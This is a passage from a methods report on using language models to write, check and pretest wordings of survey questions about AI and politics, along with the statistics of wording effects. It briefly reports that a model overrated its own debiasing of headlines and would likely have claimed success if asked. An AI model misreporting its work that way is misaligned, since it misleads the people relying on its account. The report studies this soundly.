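| Rewrite and rating | Real readers | Simulated readers |
|---|---|---|
| Milder words: perceived bias | −0.09 (not significant) | −0.44 |
| Milder words: trustworthiness | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.27 |
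| Restructured sentences: perceived bias | −0.34 | −0.96 |
| Restructured sentences: trustworthiness | +0.37 | +0.54 |

The model overestimated how well its rewriting worked. Five other OpenAI models also predicted that the milder words would help, but the words had no detectable effect on people. If an organiser had asked the model whether it had fixed the variants, it would probably have said yes.

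Whether people see two wordings together or separately also affects how they rate them. A further 100 conservatives saw each pair of headlines side by side and rated the milder versions as slightly less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 compared with 63.1. Among readers who saw only one version, the ratings did not reliably differ. Survey respondents normally see only one version too, so side-by-side reviews can overstate an improvement. They are still better for checking meaning, because reviewers need both texts to spot what has changed.

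Restructuring worked better, but it has drawbacks for survey questions. Feroz and Kunst told the model to write in a "conservative communication style", which tailors the text to one audience and doesn't necessarily make it balanced. This did no apparent harm among Democrats, who didn't see the new headlines as more biased against liberals and trusted them slightly more. But when 88 conservatives compared the new headlines with the originals, they reported a changed factual claim in 38% of judgments. A survey question rewritten this way needs another check that it still poses the same choice.

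The experiments used the headlines that a conservative pilot group had rated least trustworthy from a set of 20. Those headlines had more slant to remove than most survey questions, so the effect on a question could well be smaller.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues tried to reduce the slant in the model that writes the texts, rather than correct each text. They tested models with paired requests, such as one to criticise gun control and one to criticise Second Amendment rights. They measured *sentiment consistency*, or how even a model's tone and framing are across the two sides, and *helpfulness consistency*, or how fully it answers such requests. A model that hedges everything can score well on sentiment consistency and badly on helpfulness consistency.

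For part of the training, a judging model compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. Answers halfway between the two earned the highest reward, but evasive answers earned little even if they were balanced. Other prompts rewarded direct, substantial help. After this training, Qwen3-14B, a small open model, rose from 20.9% to 61.5% in sentiment consistency and from 51.6% to 95.1% in helpfulness consistency. The best commercial model tested scored 47.4% for sentiment and 87.6% for helpfulness.

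Models did all of this scoring. Phan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 in the final test. This guards against a model learning to score well with only one judge, but not against a slant that both judges share. Gemini also wrote the left- and right-leaning examples. If it argued one side more forcefully, as the models in Kennedy and colleagues' study of news summaries did, the halfway point between them would lean that way. The test used longer answers to chat requests, so it doesn't show that the trained model would write better survey questions.

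Organisers are unlikely to train a model for one consultation, but they can still use the paired test. They might ask a model for one sentence that makes people more comfortable with AI assistants giving political views and another that makes them less comfortable, then compare the two for force, certainty and detail. If one uses "may sometimes help" and the other "manipulates voters", the pair needs rewriting. Two equally vague sentences would also be a poor result, because they would hardly test whether framing matters.

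### Bringing in other writers and raters

**Writers for each side.** Organisers can ask people who disagree about an issue to write the reframings for their own side, or to approve a model's version of their case. This brings in points that a model tends to omit, such as arguments from values and experience, and gives each side a reason to object to weak wording. A model can also write the reframings for both sides, though it may not argue them equally well. Human advocates may overstate their case, so someone still has to check their factual claims.

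**Models from different developers.** A second developer's model can rewrite or review the first one's variants, but the two may miss the same faults. In the QAS-99 study, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same decision 83% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 72% of the time on average. Reviewers who flag few faults will often agree by chance, but the two models also agreed more than any pair of experts on a measure that corrects for this (0.73, compared with at most 0.53). Similarly, Faulborn and colleagues found that changing the model that rewrote political statements made little difference to the results. A second model still helps somewhat, since Claude flagged faults that GPT-4 missed, but approval from both models is weaker evidence than approval from two independent reviewers.

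**Participants' own words.** A crowdsourced adaptive survey lets participants add items to the questionnaire while it is running. Each participant answers an open question, and a language model filters out unusable replies and condenses the rest into short items. Later participants rate some of these items. An algorithm shows highly rated items more often, but gives every item at least a small chance of appearing so that new ones also get rated. Political scientists have used the method to find out which issues people care about and which political claims they believe.

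For the question about political views, organisers could ask people what would worry or please them about an AI assistant that gives its opinion, then build reframings from the replies. The replies might include the objection that machines shouldn't tell people what to think, which a model could leave off its own list. An adaptive survey is designed to find the most highly rated items, but organisers who want a range of frames should also keep some that only a minority finds important. Items added late have fewer ratings, so a low rank may be unreliable. The model that condenses the replies can also soften them, as happened to the criterion about work incentives in CoVal, so it is sensible to show people the condensed version and ask whether it matches what they meant.

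**Blind ratings from opposed sides.** People who disagree about the issue can rate the variants without knowing who wrote them or which are rewrites. Feroz and Kunst used a form of this in their second experiment, where Republicans and Democrats each saw one version of a headline and rated its bias against their own side. Including both groups let the researchers check that a version that seemed less biased to one group did not seem more biased to the other.

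Raters' own views can affect their ratings because people tend to see neutral coverage as biased against their side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Suppose raters score the original question from −5 (favours "Only set out the main positions") to 5 (favours "Give their own view"). People who want assistants to give a view might score it −2 on average, and their opponents 2, because each group suspects a tilt against itself. If the scores for a variant are −4 and 0, both groups have moved two points towards "Only set out the main positions", which is better evidence that the variant leans that way than either group's score alone.

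Publishing the prompts and variants lets outsiders look for a slant and test wordings that the organisers left out, though it doesn't remove the slant. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) developed a disclosure tool alongside *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research*, their task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research. Critics need the rejected texts as well as the prompts. Feroz and Kunst point out that running their prompts again would reproduce the procedure but not the exact headlines, because the model's output varies.

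### Two variants of the political-views question

The original question is whether AI assistants should give their own view on contested political questions or only set out the main positions. One variant adds the sentence "Some people may consult an AI assistant before they vote" before the question. Another, invented here as an example of a paraphrase a model might plausibly write, is "Should AI assistants take sides on contested political questions, or present the main positions fairly?" Both variants keep the original answer options.

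| Check | Reframing about elections | "Take sides" paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice | Pass | Fail |
| Sound question | Pass | Fail |
| Lean | Acceptable if a sentence on the other side accompanies it | Fail |

The reframing passes the choice check because the question and options are unchanged. The added sentence is short and true, and it doesn't imply that consulting an assistant before voting is good or bad. It will probably make people more cautious, which is acceptable in a reframing as long as other people see a sentence that may have the opposite effect, such as the one about voters who find it hard to choose a party. If reviewers rejected that second sentence, the organisers would need to replace it or drop both.

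The paraphrase reads smoothly and is about as long as the original, but it changes the choice. An assistant that suggests a compromise between two parties is giving its own view without obviously taking a side. Because the paraphrase also drops "only", an assistant that presents the main positions fairly and then adds its opinion fits neither description well. In the original wording, that counted as giving a view.

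The variant fails as a survey question because its phrase "take sides" no longer matches the option "Give their own view", and its word "fairly" implies which answer is acceptable. Both changes favour the option "Only set out the main positions". An automated score based on party vocabulary would probably miss this, since "fairly" isn't typical of either party's vocabulary. A model reviewer might miss it too, especially if it tends to favour even-handed answers. People who want assistants to give their own views would be more likely to object.

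The organisers could repair the paraphrase by restoring "give their own view" and "only" and deleting "fairly", which would make it almost the same as the original. If they want to know how talk of taking sides affects people, they can test it openly as a reframing. One group could read "Some people say that an AI assistant that gives its own view is taking sides" before the original question, and another could read "Some people say that an AI assistant that never gives its own view is dodging the question."

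## What simulated respondents can and cannot show about wording

Organisers who have checked their variants may still have 16 wordings of a question and only enough money to put a few of them to the public. A language model can answer all 16 as a thousand simulated respondents in an afternoon, so organisers may want to try the variants this way first and drop any that change the answers.

Dropping those variants would be a mistake even if the simulation were perfect. The organisers want to know whether a result depends on wording, and the variants that change the answers show that it does. Suppose 40% of people say they want AI assistants to give their own political views under 12 of the wordings, and 55% say so under the other four. If the organisers dropped those four, they would report that the 40% figure holds across wordings after removing the evidence that it doesn't.

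A simulation might still help decide which variants to test on people first, but only if the same rewordings change both simulated and real answers. Feroz and Kunst's work on headlines gives a reason to doubt this, since their simulated readers reported improvements that real readers barely noticed.

### How a simulation works

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) uses a fairly typical procedure with two openly available models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B.

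1. They took a list of real survey respondents and wrote a short description, or *persona*, of each one. It gave the person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, along the lines of "You are a 45-year-old woman with a college degree who usually votes Democratic."
2. They added a survey question with numbered options and told the model to answer as this person with a single number.
3. They read off the probability that the model gave to each number, such as 70% for "1", 25% for "2" and 5% for "3", and drew one answer at random using those probabilities. Some commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so researchers have to record the answer that the model writes.
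4. They repeated this for every persona and question. Qwen took about 25 minutes to answer 14 questions as 311 people.
5. They calibrated the results, which means adjusting the simulated answers so that the totals matched known figures from real people.

To compare two wordings, a researcher gives both to the same personas and subtracts one average answer from the other. But if the researcher calibrates the answers to each wording separately to match the same human totals, both wordings end up with the same average and any effect disappears. In their test of framing, Bang and colleagues worked out the adjustment from the unframed version and applied it unchanged to the others.

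The comparison also needs a baseline, because simulated respondents can answer differently even when the wording stays the same. When real Americans answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, they switched sides of the scale in 8.1% of cases. Most of the usual kinds of persona switched about twice as often on Qwen, while Gemma's personas mostly switched less often than people do. Running the original wording twice shows how much of a difference between wordings comes from this randomness.

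A persona also contains very little about a person, and models tend to overestimate how well those few details predict the person's answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. The models at best matched the table in predicting individuals' answers on American attitudes, and they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on questions from the World Values Survey. People's politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks in real data, but up to 67% in the simulated data. The larger models stereotyped people at least as much as the smallest one.

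Chen and colleagues did not vary the wording, but their results still matter to organisers who want to know whether a frame moves Democrats more than Republicans. If the simulated Democrats and Republicans are caricatures, the difference in how they react to a frame may be exaggerated.

### Reactions to typos, option order and paraphrases

In an early study, *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues compared models' reactions to wording with patterns that survey researchers had already found in people. They changed Pew Research Center questions in five ways that tend to shift people's answers, including swapping "allow" for "forbid", reversing the options and adding a "don't know" option. They also made three changes that people usually ignore, such as swapping letters inside words ("Ovearll, do you tihnk"). This produced 2,578 pairs of questions,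 and nine models answered each version 50 times.

None of the nine models followed the human pattern on all five changes, and each gave significantly different answers to some of the misspelled questions. Llama 2 70B matched people most closely, but the misspellings affected its answers on three of the five sets of questions. A simulated shift between two variants is therefore hard to interpret. It could reflect a difference that people would also notice, or it could have as little to do with meaning as the models' reactions to misspellings such as "tihnk".

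Two other results bear on how organisers might choose a model:

- **Training for chat made the mismatch worse.** Llama 2's chat versions, which had extra training on human feedback, tended to react less than the base versions to changes that move people, and more to the misspellings.
- **Matching people's opinions did not guarantee matching their reactions.** Two versions of GPT-3.5 came almost equally close to Pew's real results but reacted very differently to changes in the questions. Reproducing a known poll is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict wording effects.

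The study's models are now several generations old, and the researchers relied on trends from earlier research instead of putting the changed questions to people. Some question pairs also differed in more than the intended way. In the example of "allow" and "forbid", one version asks whether voting is a privilege that the state can limit, and the other asks whether it is a fundamental right that nobody should forbid, so the two versions also frame voting differently.

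Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested nine newer models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They made ten kinds of change, five to the question text and most of the rest to the answer options. Each model answered every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. The models had no personas, so the study shows how they respond by default.

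All nine models favoured whichever option came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when that answer was listed last instead of first. Tjuatja and colleagues note that people reading a written questionnaire tend to favour options near the top. A simulated test of option order for an online consultation could therefore show an effect in the wrong direction.

For most models, paraphrasing the whole question changed the answers more than replacing five words with synonyms. In all but one model, paraphrasing the question and reversing the options together changed the answers most. Answers were also less stable on longer scales. Some models would be of little use for political questions in any wording. Qwen2.5-7B gave no usable answer to questions about elections in 91.3% of cases, even when the questions were unchanged.

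Larger models' answers changed less when the wording changed. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often matched their original distribution of answers exactly on more than half of the changed questions, while the smallest model did so on fewer than 5%. This measure is strict, because a model that answers partly at random will rarely produce the same distribution twice, even for an identical question. The smallest models were also the most random, and the study did not run the original wording a second time for comparison, so the figures mix sensitivity to wording with random variation.

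### Four news messages, with people and with personas

Those two studies did not put the same changed questions to people. Bang and colleagues could compare simulated answers with human ones from an American framing experiment, which Hopkins and Mummolo published in 2017 and a later researcher repeated with new samples. People in the control group rated federal spending in five areas: crime, terrorism, help for the poor, health care and boosting the economy. Four other groups each saw a news-style message about one topic, which was crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus. The experiment gives 20 effects, one for each message on each spending question.

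Bang and colleagues simulated 400 people in each group. They measured each effect as the difference between the framed group and the control group, in standard deviations of the human control group's answers. The table gives results before calibration.

| Respondents | Average effect of a message on its own topic | Multiple of the human effect | Correlation with the 20 human effects |
|---|---|---|---|
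| People | 0.10 | | |
| Qwen, demographic personas | 0.64 | 6.3 | 0.85 |
| Qwen, richer personas | 0.39 | 3.8 | 0.84 |
| Gemma, demographic personas | 0.45 | 4.4 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, richer personas | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.70 |

If 60% of people support a proposal on a yes/no question, the standard deviation is about 49 percentage points, so an effect of 0.10 would move support by about five points and an effect of 0.64 by about 31. An organiser who rejected any variant that moved simulated support by more than five points would discard many harmless ones, because a wording that moved people by one point might move the simulated respondents by six.

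The researchers devised the richer personas themselves. Besides demographics, each persona has a level of interest in politics, importance ratings for six basic values, and a list of issues on which the person departs from their party's usual view. The researchers drew these traits at random from fixed distributions, without looking at anyone's answers. The extra detail may reduce the overreaction because it gives the model information beyond the message, although the study doesn't show which traits helped.

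The simulated effects were between 3.1 and 7.2 times the human ones, depending on the model, the type of persona and the adjustments to the answers, so organisers can't correct a simulated effect by always dividing it by six. To find the right number for a new question, they would need the human answers that the simulation was meant to replace.

The correlation of 0.85 looks more promising, because it suggests that Qwen got the pattern of effects roughly right, even though it got their sizes wrong. But in four of the 20 cases, the message and the spending question are about the same topic. If the messages moved people mainly in those four cases, a model could score well just by connecting a message about health care with a question about health care. Organisers have a harder problem, because all of their opening sentences concern the same question, and they need to know whether the one about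 elections moves people more than the one about candour. Bang and colleagues don't report how well the models ranked different messages on a single question.

Gemma's correlation of 0.59 is another reason for caution, because an organiser would not know in advance whether their own model would perform more like Qwen or Gemma. The original experiment is also old enough that the models' training data may have included descriptions of it, which could have made their results better than they would be on new material.

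The experiment tested messages, not rewordings of a question, so its results apply more to opening sentences and briefing material than to paraphrases. It also used only two medium-sized open models. In another part of the study, Bang and colleagues tried a leading commercial model, GPT-6.1-Sol, which exaggerated party differences more than either open model. That result gives little reason to assume that a stronger model would react to frames more like a person, although GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform.

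### Evidence that models can be stable

Models don't overreact to every change of wording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested five models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test in English, Spanish and French. The models answered as themselves on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

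The researchers reworded the statements by *round-trip translation*, using the program DeepL to translate each one into German and then back into its original language. This changed 53 of the 62 English statements. Across all the models, average answers to the original and reworded statements were strongly correlated (0.92 in English, 0.93 in Spanish and 0.94 in French).

Organisers could use the same method to make a few paraphrases of their own. It is inexpensive and prevents anyone from choosing a wording that suits them. But some sentences come back unchanged, and translation can alter meaning, so the results need the same checks as any other paraphrase. A translation program also tends to produce certain wordings, so a few paraphrases from one program and one language are a narrow sample of the possible wordings.

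Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, also found that paraphrasing had little effect. They asked models to choose between two countries on questions such as which has cooler people or a higher life expectancy. They asked these questions either on their own or as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post, and call this the deployment context. On Llama 3.3 70B, they compared the effect of deployment context with the effects of paraphrasing the question and changing the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is.

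| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 30 comparisons. Three is not clearly more than that, so paraphrasing may have had no effect here.

This seems to conflict with Rupprecht and colleagues, who found that the same model gave a different spread of answers to many of the changed questions. But they counted any departure from the original spread as a change, while Trhlik and colleagues counted only differences larger than chance would usually produce. A choice between two countries also leaves less room for small changes than a ten-point scale does.

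Large models that answer without an assigned persona may give fairly consistent answers when a paraphrase keeps the meaning, but that doesn't make them good judges of whether a paraphrase will change people's answers. "Assistance to the poor" probably looked like a harmless substitute for "welfare" until people answered the two questions very differently. A model that gave the same answer to both would have missed the effect.

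The results on context also affect how organisers should run a simulation. If an essay task can change a model's choices more than a paraphrase does, the persona and instructions surrounding a question may do so too. This is an inference, because Trhlik and colleagues did not use personas. Still, it makes sense to keep everything except the variant identical, and then to repeat the test with a second set of instructions. If the ranking of the variants changes, it depends on the set-up as well as the wording.

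### How a high correlation can hide a shift

Answers to individual statements can look stable while the totals move. Despite the correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' results, four of the five models scored further to the right on the economic scale with the reworded English statements, by between 0.9 and 2.5 units. With the original statements, the most and least left-wing models were only 1.4 units apart. The researchers don't treat these shifts as a pure effect of wording, because the models answered the two versions in separate sessions.

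A correlation measures whether the statements that had high agreement before still have high agreement relative to the others. It ignores a change that affects them all equally. Suppose an organiser asks five questions about AI in two wordings and gets these levels of support:

| Question | Original wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 28% |
| B | 35% | 43% |
| C | 50% | 58% |
| D | 65% | 73% |
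| E | 80% | 88% |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1, although support is eight points higher on every question, enough to move question C from a tie to a clear majority.

Smaller, less regular changes can also add up. The economic score on the Political Compass uses only 18 of the 62 statements. Each answer to one of them earns a certain number of points, and the score is

*E* = *S* / 8 + 0.38,

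where *S* is the sum of the points. To move the score by two units, the sum has to change by 16 points, which is less than one point per statement on average. It could come from small changes on many statements or large changes on a few. The other 44 statements have no effect on the economic score, but they still count towards the correlation, so they can keep it high while the 18 change.

The correlation also stays high because a model's answers vary so much between statements. Suppose its average answers have a standard deviation of 1 on the scale from 0 to 3, and rewording shifts each one by a separate random amount with a standard deviation of 0.4. The correlation would be about 1 / √(1 + 0.4²), or 0.93, close to what Levy Yeyati and colleagues found. The shifts would largely cancel out in the economic score if about half made the model look more left-wing and half more right-wing, but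 they would add up if most went the same way.

In a similar case, Trhlik and colleagues had models rank 50 outcomes, such as a nuclear war, one death averted or a payment of $100. Rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, yet 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In nearly every context, the models ranked saving a life above a small payment. Large gaps like that keep the correlation high, even when outcomes that are close together change places.

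Bang and colleagues asked their simulated people the same 14 questions in a second wording and measured how well each person's answers agreed between the two versions. Every type of persona became less consistent, but the more detailed ones kept the most consistency. This shows that simulated people can hold their positions relative to one another when the wording changes, but not whether the wording moved the average, because the researchers calibrated each version separately to human totals.

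A consultation usually reports the level of support for one proposal, so organisers who run a simulation should compare the averages for that question, in percentage points. A high correlation across a whole questionnaire would be little help in judging whether a particular question's wording had changed its result.

### Which uses survive

To find broken questions, organisers can give a model personas with strong, explicit opinions. One might believe that AI assistants should always give their own view on political questions, and another that they should never do so. The two should choose opposite options in every paraphrase. Each persona's answer should also switch between "yes" and "no" when the polarity of a yes/no question is reversed. If it doesn't, someone should reread the question, because it may contain a stray negative or an option that no longer fits.

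None of these studies tested this use, but it requires much less of the model. The tendency to follow a description too closely makes a model a poor stand-in for the public, but it is useful for checking a question's logic. A question may fail the check because the model made a mistake, and passing doesn't mean that people will understand it. As with models that review questions against a checklist, the result is a list of possible problems for a person to review.

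**Choosing which variants to test first.** The evidence for this use is weaker, because the correlations between simulated and human effects were only moderate on one of the two models and may owe a lot to matching topics. Simulation is still reasonable here if a wrong guess would do little harm. If organisers can test only six of their 16 variants, they could pick the three with the largest simulated effects and three at random from the rest. If the random three change people's answers as much as the others, the simulation was probably little help for this question. Six variants allow only a rough check, but without the random three the organisers couldn't find out what the simulation had missed. A formal test of how well simulated answers match human ones also needs answers from people.

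Simulations can't show that a variant is safe. Tjuatja and colleagues found that some models did not react to changes that shift people's answers, so a simulated effect of zero is not evidence that people will treat two wordings alike. A large simulated effect doesn't prove that people will treat them differently either, given how strongly the personas reacted to news messages.

**Estimating the size of an effect.** Simulated effects are too large, so a human survey planned from them could recruit too few people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.64 standard deviations, the figure from Qwen's simulations, a survey needs about 40 people per wording. To detect the real average of 0.10, it needs nearly 1,600. An organiser who recruited only 40 per wording would probably find no significant difference and might conclude that the wording had no effect.

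## Putting the variants to people and analysing the answers

Organisers must assign the variants to people at random to find out how much each one shifts real opinion. First, they have to decide how many variants each person will answer, and whether the result should apply only to the wordings in the survey or also to others that someone could have written. If they want it to apply to both, the true margin of error can be several times the one a poll normally reports.

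### One variant per person, or several

The simplest design is a split-ballot experiment with more than two wordings, in which each person answers one variant. The introduction, the answer options and the question's place in the survey stay the same for everyone. Nobody sees a second wording, so people read the question much as they would in an ordinary survey. But different people answer each variant, which adds noise to every comparison.

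If everyone answers every variant, that noise largely disappears. As Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) explain in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, a person's general tendency to give high or low answers affects both conditions equally, so it drops out of the difference between them. *Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments* (2014) estimates that designs with separate groups need four to eight times as many people. It used simulations of field experiments on gift exchange, so the ratio may be quite different for surveys.

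Showing the same person two variants of a question can also distort the measured effect of wording. Someone who has just said that AI assistants should only set out the main positions will probably recognise a reworded version and repeat the answer, which would hide a wording effect. Someone else may look for the difference between the two questions and respond to that, which would exaggerate the effect. Seeing two versions together affected how Feroz and Kunst's readers rated headlines, so one variant per person is the safer default.

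Organisers can still get more from each participant in two ways:

- **One wording for each of several questions.** A person might answer ten value questions, each in a randomly drawn wording. Kaufman did this with three topics. The computer should make a separate draw for each question, so that nobody systematically gets the safety frame throughout.
- **A second wording some time later.** This suits polarity reversals, because it identifies people who answer "no" to both versions. Some people change their minds anyway, so a random subset should get the same wording twice for comparison.

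In a deliberation, organisers should assign the same wording to everyone in a group, because participants will repeat its framing to one another. The number of groups then matters more than the number of people.

No published study seems to have randomly assigned people to model-written wordings of the same survey question and compared their answers. Feroz and Kunst ran a similar experiment with headlines. *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025) reports people's ratings of model-written questionnaire items rather than a wording experiment. People found the items less clear after a model had "pretested" and revised them (2.86, compared with 3.16 before), and experts found the revised items more biased. These ratings are a further reason to check a model's revisions, but they don't show whether the revisions would change anyone's answers. So nobody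 can yet say how much answers to a value question about AI typically vary across model-written wordings.

### Why the wordings count as a sample

Survey analysts treat respondents as a sample of the people they might have asked, but they rarely treat the question as one of many they might have written. The psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake in the title of a 1973 article, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In work on implicit attitudes, Wolsiefer explains that an analysis that ignores variation between test materials supports conclusions about other people only if they see exactly the same materials.

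Suppose organisers give 1,000 people a sentence about jobs before a question, give another 1,000 a sentence about safety, and find a six-point gap in their answers. An ordinary significance test addresses whether those two sentences would produce a gap among other people. The organisers probably want to make the broader claim that framing a question around jobs has a different effect from framing it around safety, but a different pair of sentences might have produced no gap.

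*AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) expresses this mathematically by splitting the uncertainty in such an experiment into parts due to the choice of texts, the random assignment of people, and differences in how people react. With only one possible text on each side, the first part is zero and the usual formula applies. The smaller error is correct for those two texts, but it doesn't apply to the broader claim about frames.

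The mistake can produce many false findings. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with linguistic materials and found that, in extreme cases, standard tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which is at least half the time for a test with a nominal rate of 5%. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that running one analysis over people and another over materials does not fully solve the problem.

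Judd, Westfall and Kenny recommend a more complete solution in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012): a *mixed model*, which estimates how much answers vary between people and between materials, and includes both in the margin of error. The political scientists Clifford, Leeper and Rainey apply similar reasoning to the choice of issue in an experiment. In *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling* (2024), they warn that a result may depend on the topic that researchers happened to pick. *The limits and strengths of single topic experiments* summarises their approach as drawing a random sample of topics, running the same experiment on each, and pooling the results with a model that also estimates how much the effect varies. Organisers can use the same method with a sample of question wordings.

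A model's variants are at best a sample of what that model would write in response to that prompt, after the organisers' checks. They are not a random sample of everything that people might write, so the calculation needs a separate term for any slant the variants share.

### The error of an average over several wordings

Suppose organisers draw *J* variants at random from a large stock, all from one source, and divide *N* people equally among them. Person *i*'s answer to variant *j* is

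*y*ᵢⱼ = *θ* + *b* + *w*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

- *θ* is the average answer across all the wordings that the organisers would accept as fair. It has to be an average because, as Kaufman argues, no single wording is neutral.
- *b* is the shared bias, or how far the average across all of this source's wordings is from *θ*.
- *w*ⱼ is how far variant *j* is from its source's average. Its variance, *τ*², is the between-wording variance.
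- *e*ᵢⱼ is how far the person's answer is from the average for that variant. Its variance is *σ*².

In Kaufman's model, a single push *β* takes the place of *b* and *w*ⱼ. Separating them matters because only *w*ⱼ tends to cancel when organisers average over variants. The average of all the answers is

*ȳ* = *θ* + *b* + (Σ*w*ⱼ)/*J* + (Σ*e*ᵢⱼ)/*N*.

The variance of an average of independent quantities is their variance divided by how many there are. Therefore

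Var(*ȳ*) = *τ*²/*J* + *σ*²/*N*.

The shared bias is the same in every answer, so neither more variants nor more people will reduce it. Including it gives the root-mean-square error, which is roughly the typical distance between the result and *θ*:

√(*b*² + *τ*²/*J* + *σ*²/*N*).

In a hypothetical survey of 2,000 people, support is 55% and the standard deviation between wordings is five percentage points. For a yes/no answer, *σ*² is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives 1.1 points, the standard error an ordinary poll would use. The table adds the error from wording, with and without a shared bias of four points.

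| Variants | People per variant | Standard error, in points | Total error with a shared bias of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 400 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 100 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

With one wording, the poll would report a margin of error of about two points either way, but as an estimate of *θ* the result has a margin of about ten points, even with no shared bias. Recruiting another 2,000 people would only reduce the standard error from 5.12 to 5.06. Using five wordings with the original 2,000 people would halve the standard error.

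Each additional variant helps less than the one before. If each of the 2,000 people got their own variant, the standard error would still be 1.1 points. The organisers would also have 2,000 sentences to check and only one answer to each, so they couldn't tell which sentences had changed people's answers. With these numbers, about 20 variants give most of the benefit.

The last column shows that, with one source, going from five to 20 variants reduces the total error by only 0.4 points, and no number of variants or people could bring it below four. The reported margin of error would still shrink, so the organisers would become more confident in a result that was about four points out. They can reduce *b* only by changing the wordings or by adding sources with different slants. If half the variants came from a source with a bias of +4 and half from one with a bias of −2, the shared bias would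 be +1, but using two models that both lean by +4 would leave it at +4.

Organisers can calculate a standard error without knowing *τ* in advance. If the groups are the same size, it is the standard deviation of the variants' average answers divided by √*J*. This includes the error from both wording and sampling, because both affect each average. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) uses the same calculation for simulated agents. Organisers who use only one wording can't estimate the error from wording, because they have no second average to compare.

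With few variants, the estimate is rough, so the margin of error has to be wider. The usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78 for five variants and 2.09 for 20, which makes the margins in the invented survey about 6.9 and 3.3 points. If organisers deliberately choose the same number of variants from each frame, they should calculate the error within each frame and then combine the results, because the variants are no longer one random draw.

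### Testing whether two frames differ

An ordinary significance test can easily go wrong. Using the same invented numbers, suppose that jobs frames and safety frames have the same effect on average, but individual sentences within each frame vary by five points. Organisers give one jobs sentence to 1,000 people and one safety sentence to another 1,000. A test that ignores the choice of sentence would find a significant difference about 56% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. With ten sentences per frame, the same test would still find one about 17% of the time.

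Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, found this problem in surveys of simulated respondents. They used ten models and descriptions of 100 shoppers. Each simulated shopper read a customer's remark, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", and said whether they would be interested in the product. A model had written 50 versions of this remark. The researchers split the versions into two halves and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half. Any significant result was a false alarm, because the comparison was set up to have no real difference.

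The *sign test* counts how many shoppers said "yes" more often to one half, and the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also considers the size of each shopper's difference. In the worst cases, these standard tests gave false alarms more than 80% of the time when the nominal rate was 5%. In the breakdown by model, which covers six set-ups, the sign test's false-alarm rate reached 72%.

Both tests treat each shopper as independent evidence. But if "I'm looking to add sneakers to my collection" puts off nearly all of them, 50 shoppers can agree because of that one sentence. Helm and Priebe estimated that 9% to 48% of the variation due to rewording was shared across shoppers, depending on the model. One of the ten models always answered "yes", so they couldn't estimate this for it.

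Their alternative, a sign-flip test, treats the wordings as the evidence:

1. Pair each wording of message A with a wording of message B. For each pair, average the difference in "yes" answers over all the respondents.
2. Average these differences to get the overall result, *T*.
3. Randomly give each pair's difference a plus or minus sign and recalculate the average. Repeat this many times. If the messages have the same effect, either sign is equally likely.
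4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as *T*.

In the breakdown by model, this test gave false alarms at most 8% of the time, but it needs enough wordings. With *M* pairs there are 2^*M* possible patterns of signs, and at least two of them, the actual pattern and its exact opposite, give an average as far from zero as *T*. The smallest exact two-sided p-value is therefore 2/2^*M*. That is 6.25% for five pairs and 3.1% for six, so the test needs at least six pairs to be significant at the 5% level.

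Helm and Priebe nevertheless report significant results with five wordings, in up to 67% of trials that compared sneakers with boots. Their procedure draws the signs at random instead of going through every pattern, so an estimated p-value can fall below 5% by chance. With 1,000 draws, that would happen in only about 6% of trials, which is too few to explain the 67%. Organisers shouldn't use the paper's figures for five wordings to plan a survey.

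Another problem with the paper's equations is that they give wording *j* of message A the same shift as wording *j* of message B. When the two messages have the same effect, these shifts cancel and the standard tests should work. The experiment produced false alarms because its two halves contained different sentences, each with its own shift. Helm and Priebe's finding still holds, but the equations need a separate wording effect for each message to explain it.

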